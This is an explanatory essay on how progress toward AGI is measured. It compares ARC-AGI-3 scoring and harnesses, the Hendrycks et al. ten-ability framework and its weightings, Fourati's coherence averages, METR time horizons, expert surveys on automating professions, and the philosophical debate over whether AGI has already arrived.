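The set-up, or "harness", is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it made such a difference to GPT-5.6 Sol because the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move, while OpenAI's kept it and summarised older material. Chollet replied that it is fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not software made for the benchmark.

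ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how, by September, the official harness let a model choose which notes to carry forward. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the much higher result with OpenAI's own harness. People remember why they made their last move, so the comparison seems fairer when a model can too.

A score of 100 percent is also a higher standard than "humans can solve it" suggests. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game if at least two of them finished it, so the average person may have failed many of the accepted games.

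The formula also compares machines with a fairly good player. The foundation ranks everyone who completed a level by number of actions and uses the player just above the middle, or the third best if four or five people finished. At launch it used the second best of the ten, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. If the second-best player needed 10 actions and the new reference player needs 12, the change raises the score of a machine that takes 20 actions from 25 to 36 percent.

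The score counts only actions, not the thinking behind them. The foundation chose this measure because it makes people and machines easy to compare. If it had counted money or energy, the machines would have looked much less efficient. GPT-6 Astra's official run cost $26,000 for 55 games, or about $470 each, while people could finish most games in a few minutes.

A single score also combines different strengths. *Tycho* (2026) compares several ways of building an agent for these games. One agent used 57 percent as many actions as humans on the levels it completed, but another completed four more levels.

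Researchers disagree about which ability the games test. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend on how well a system perceives the grid, not how well it plans. The foundation had ruled out perception as the main obstacle because Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97 percent on one game when researchers gave it a handmade strategy. But the model still scored 0 on another game with the same strategy, and a handmade strategy could do some of the perceiving for the model.

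Developers could also have trained newer models on similar games, since the format has been public since March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. Opus 5 quickly worked out games with common rules but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

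The foundation uses its tests to measure a "residual gap" between people and machines, and it makes a new version when machines close the gap on the old one. It never intended a perfect score to mean that AGI had arrived. The tests are good for finding out what machines still can't do, but a forecaster can't extrapolate from one version to the next because each has its own scale.

### Ten abilities, equally weighted

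Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence and gave each a maximum of 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
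| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Long-term storage means remembering new experiences, such as a conversation from the day before. Both models scored zero on it.

The definition covers a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so examiners can use new questions if a model has memorised the old ones. People grade the systems themselves, which also leaves room for judgement. The human standard is higher than it sounds, because a score of 100 percent represents somebody who has mastered all ten areas, which the paper distinguishes from having a college degree. A graduate who had forgotten all their calculus would lose two points, and one with no ear for music would lose one point.

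Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they say that other weights could be reasonable, and the choice affects GPT-5's score considerably. With equal weights, GPT-5 scores 57 percent. It would score 66 percent (86 of 130 points) if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, and 50 percent (65 of 130) if the three memory abilities counted double instead.

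| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten equal | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics doubled | 35% | 66% |
| The three memory abilities doubled | 25% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so one zero makes the whole result zero.

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The weights also don't affect what counts as AGI, because a system with full marks on all ten abilities gets 100 percent under any of these methods. But they do affect estimates of how far away AGI is. In late 2025, one forecaster could have put GPT-5 two-thirds of the way to AGI and another halfway, using the same test results but different weights.

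### Averages and bottlenecks

Fourati objects that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. He uses a family of averages instead. For scores s₁ to s₁₀,

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The average approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0 and becomes the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 and calls this a measure of coherence. GPT-4 scores 7 percent on it and GPT-5 scores 24 percent.

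He reports a geometric mean of 16 percent for GPT-5 rather than zero because he replaces the zero for memory storage with a floor of one-millionth of full marks. The result depends heavily on that floor. A floor a thousand times smaller would give about 8 percent, and a floor of 1 percent of full marks would give about 40 percent. The choice of floor also affects the coherence score.

The geometric mean is very sensitive to improvements in the weakest ability. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 3 points out of 10, the ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60 percent, while the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54 percent. Anyone extrapolating from past geometric means would not have predicted that jump.

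Fourati supports his figure of 24 percent by comparing it with GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18 percent on the second ARC test. But the percentages have different units, so their similarity is weak evidence. By July 2026 the best models scored about 90 percent on that test.

The idea behind the measure is still sound for many jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 percent overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and an assistant who forgets every conversation can't run a months-long project. But a strict bottleneck is unacceptable as a definition of general intelligence. A scholar blind from birth would score zero on visual processing, so the geometric mean would put their general intelligence at zero.

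Fourati also applied his method to 17 AI benchmarks, using scores for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and two other models. Models with similar averages differed much more in coherence, so the method can reveal weaknesses that don't show in an average. He recommends reporting both numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, which avoids having to choose weights.

### Hours of work

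Another approach is to measure how much human work a machine can replace. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a measure it calls the time horizon. METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The best model at that point had a horizon of about an hour, and the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

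Unlike IQ scores and ARC results, this measure has a unit with a meaning outside the test. An eight-hour horizon is eight times as long as a one-hour horizon, regardless of the scale chosen. It can also be used to make predictions that may turn out to be wrong. Three doublings from March 2025 lead to a horizon of eight hours in December 2026, and by then agents could often finish software tasks that take people a day or more.

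If the trend continues from eight hours in December 2026, the horizon will reach a working month (160 hours) in mid-2029 and a working year (2,000 hours) in the second half of 2031. If the horizon doubled every four months instead, it would reach those lengths in the first half of 2028 and the second half of 2029. So the premise that no other measure is adequate is too strong, at least for forecasts about software.

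For general intelligence the measure has serious limits:

- Success half the time is a low standard for most jobs. When METR required 80 percent success, horizons were several times shorter.
- The people METR timed were often new to the code they worked on. An employee who knows the code may need much less time, so the horizon in that employee's hours is shorter.
- Most of the tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check at the end. Much professional work has neither.
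- Horizons vary with the kind of work. OpenAI's October 2026 figures for its research agents imply a horizon of only a few hours, and the agents did far better at some types of task than at others.

The number of hours a task takes also doesn't measure the ability it requires. Copying out a telephone directory takes longer than proving a short theorem but requires less ability. An employer can use the trend to judge roughly which software jobs to expect machines to do next, but nobody can use it to predict when machines will be able to negotiate a treaty or comfort a patient.

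### Whole professions

Some forecasters ask about entire jobs. Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013 about a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median expert thought there was a 50% chance that such a machine would exist by some point between 2040 and 2050.

The definition usefully includes the planning and judgement that short tests leave out. But "most professions" could mean most job titles or the jobs that most people do. Professions also include physical work, so the date when machines meet the definition depends partly on progress in robotics. And a typical human can't perform surgery, so the standard for surgery must be the ability of a typical surgeon, which is much higher.

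Small changes in wording can shift experts' forecasts by decades. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which experts predicted when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date was 2047 for that question and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. The experts may have pictured isolated tasks when answering the first question and whole jobs when answering the second.

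In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, used a stricter threshold, which requires AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile. This removes the ambiguity about the typical human, because the machine has to be better than about nine in ten people who do the job. But the threshold is also harder to check, because somebody would have to rank the professionals first, and supervisors' ratings are too inconsistent to do that reliably. In occupations with an objective measure of success, such as competitive programming, the ranking already exists.

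### Which humans?

These measures compare machines with very different people:

| Measure | People used for comparison | What determines the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | None | The reference machine |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Untrained people who completed the level | Equal games, with later levels counting more |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult who has mastered every area | Ten equal shares |
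| Time horizon | Skilled people working against the clock | The choice of tasks |
| Most professions | A typical worker in each | How one counts professions |
| 90th percentile | Nearly the best workers | The choice of occupations |

A machine could meet one of these standards for human-level ability years before it meets another. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a hypothetical company that invites you to test its new human-level AI. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise your phone number, and it fails at both. The company replies that most people would fail too, so its claim holds if the standard is an average person without a pencil.

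If the standard is instead the best specialist in every field, no person has ever met it. Nobody is both a leading surgeon and a leading mathematician, let alone an expert in a hundred professions. Even a machine that did only average work in all hundred would have a wider range than any human. Hendrycks and colleagues chose an educated individual as their standard partly to avoid comparing machines with what they call a superhuman aggregate.

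Yampolskiy also notes that the comparison can be unfair in the other direction. He argues that if developers had combined the AI programs of 2020 into a single system, it would have outperformed any one person on average across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. By then, computers could translate between hundreds of languages and win most games. But separate programs aren't a single agent unless someone combines them, and the average over "all possible problems" includes a vast number that nobody wants to solve.

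Yampolskiy's main claim is that people aren't generally intelligent either. By his definition, a general agent can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Programs can use a photograph of the retina to estimate a person's age and whether they smoke, and he doubts that any human could learn to do this efficiently. In an example from LeCun, a surgeon randomly rearranges the million fibres of a baby's optic nerve. The child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. A program that didn't rely on this wouldn't be affected.

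These examples show that human abilities are adapted to a particular kind of world, but not that people lack general intelligence in the ordinary sense, which doesn't require doing well at every conceivable task. Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, draws the same distinction, using "generality" for the range of tasks within human experience and "universality" for a wider range. By Yampolskiy's stricter definition, AGI is the same as superintelligence, so a forecast of AGI in his sense can't be compared with a forecast of machines that match people.

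### Is it already here?

In early 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with their colleagues Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen, argued in *Nature* that machines already had general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their argument and includes replies from other philosophers.

The four start from a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but say we can recognise clear cases without one. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and they argue we should judge machines the same way. Language models now perform at expert level in many fields, which is more than we ask of a person before calling them intelligent.

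Tim Maudlin replied that behaviour isn't enough to show intelligence. In principle, an enormous table of answers to every possible question could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer. Maudlin compared this to recognising fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough, but not if you know that many people have worked hard to make convincing fakes.

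Maudlin is right that the same answers can be stronger evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine. But this matters less to a forecaster who only wants to know what machines will be able to do. If a machine can do almost all of people's mental work, including work nobody has tested it on, the effects on employment will be much the same whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

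Daniel Story points out that the article defines AGI by what humans can do, yet accuses critics of bias towards humans when they say that human abilities include controlling a body. The four could answer that moving a body isn't a cognitive task, but they would then need to say which tasks are cognitive and how many a system may fail while still doing "almost all" of them.

Another of their replies conflicts directly with Chollet's approach. Critics say that language models need far more examples than children do, and the article answers that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a single year. The two are equally skilled at chess. But Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently someone learns, so for him the faster learner has shown more intelligence, and more data about chess masters wouldn't settle the disagreement.

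Aguilera Briones tested a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that it held under definitions based on task performance but failed under Chollet's definition and the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. He couldn't decide whether it held under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing workers. The ARC-AGI-3 results from later in 2026 weaken the case against the claim under Chollet's definition, but they don't change GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.
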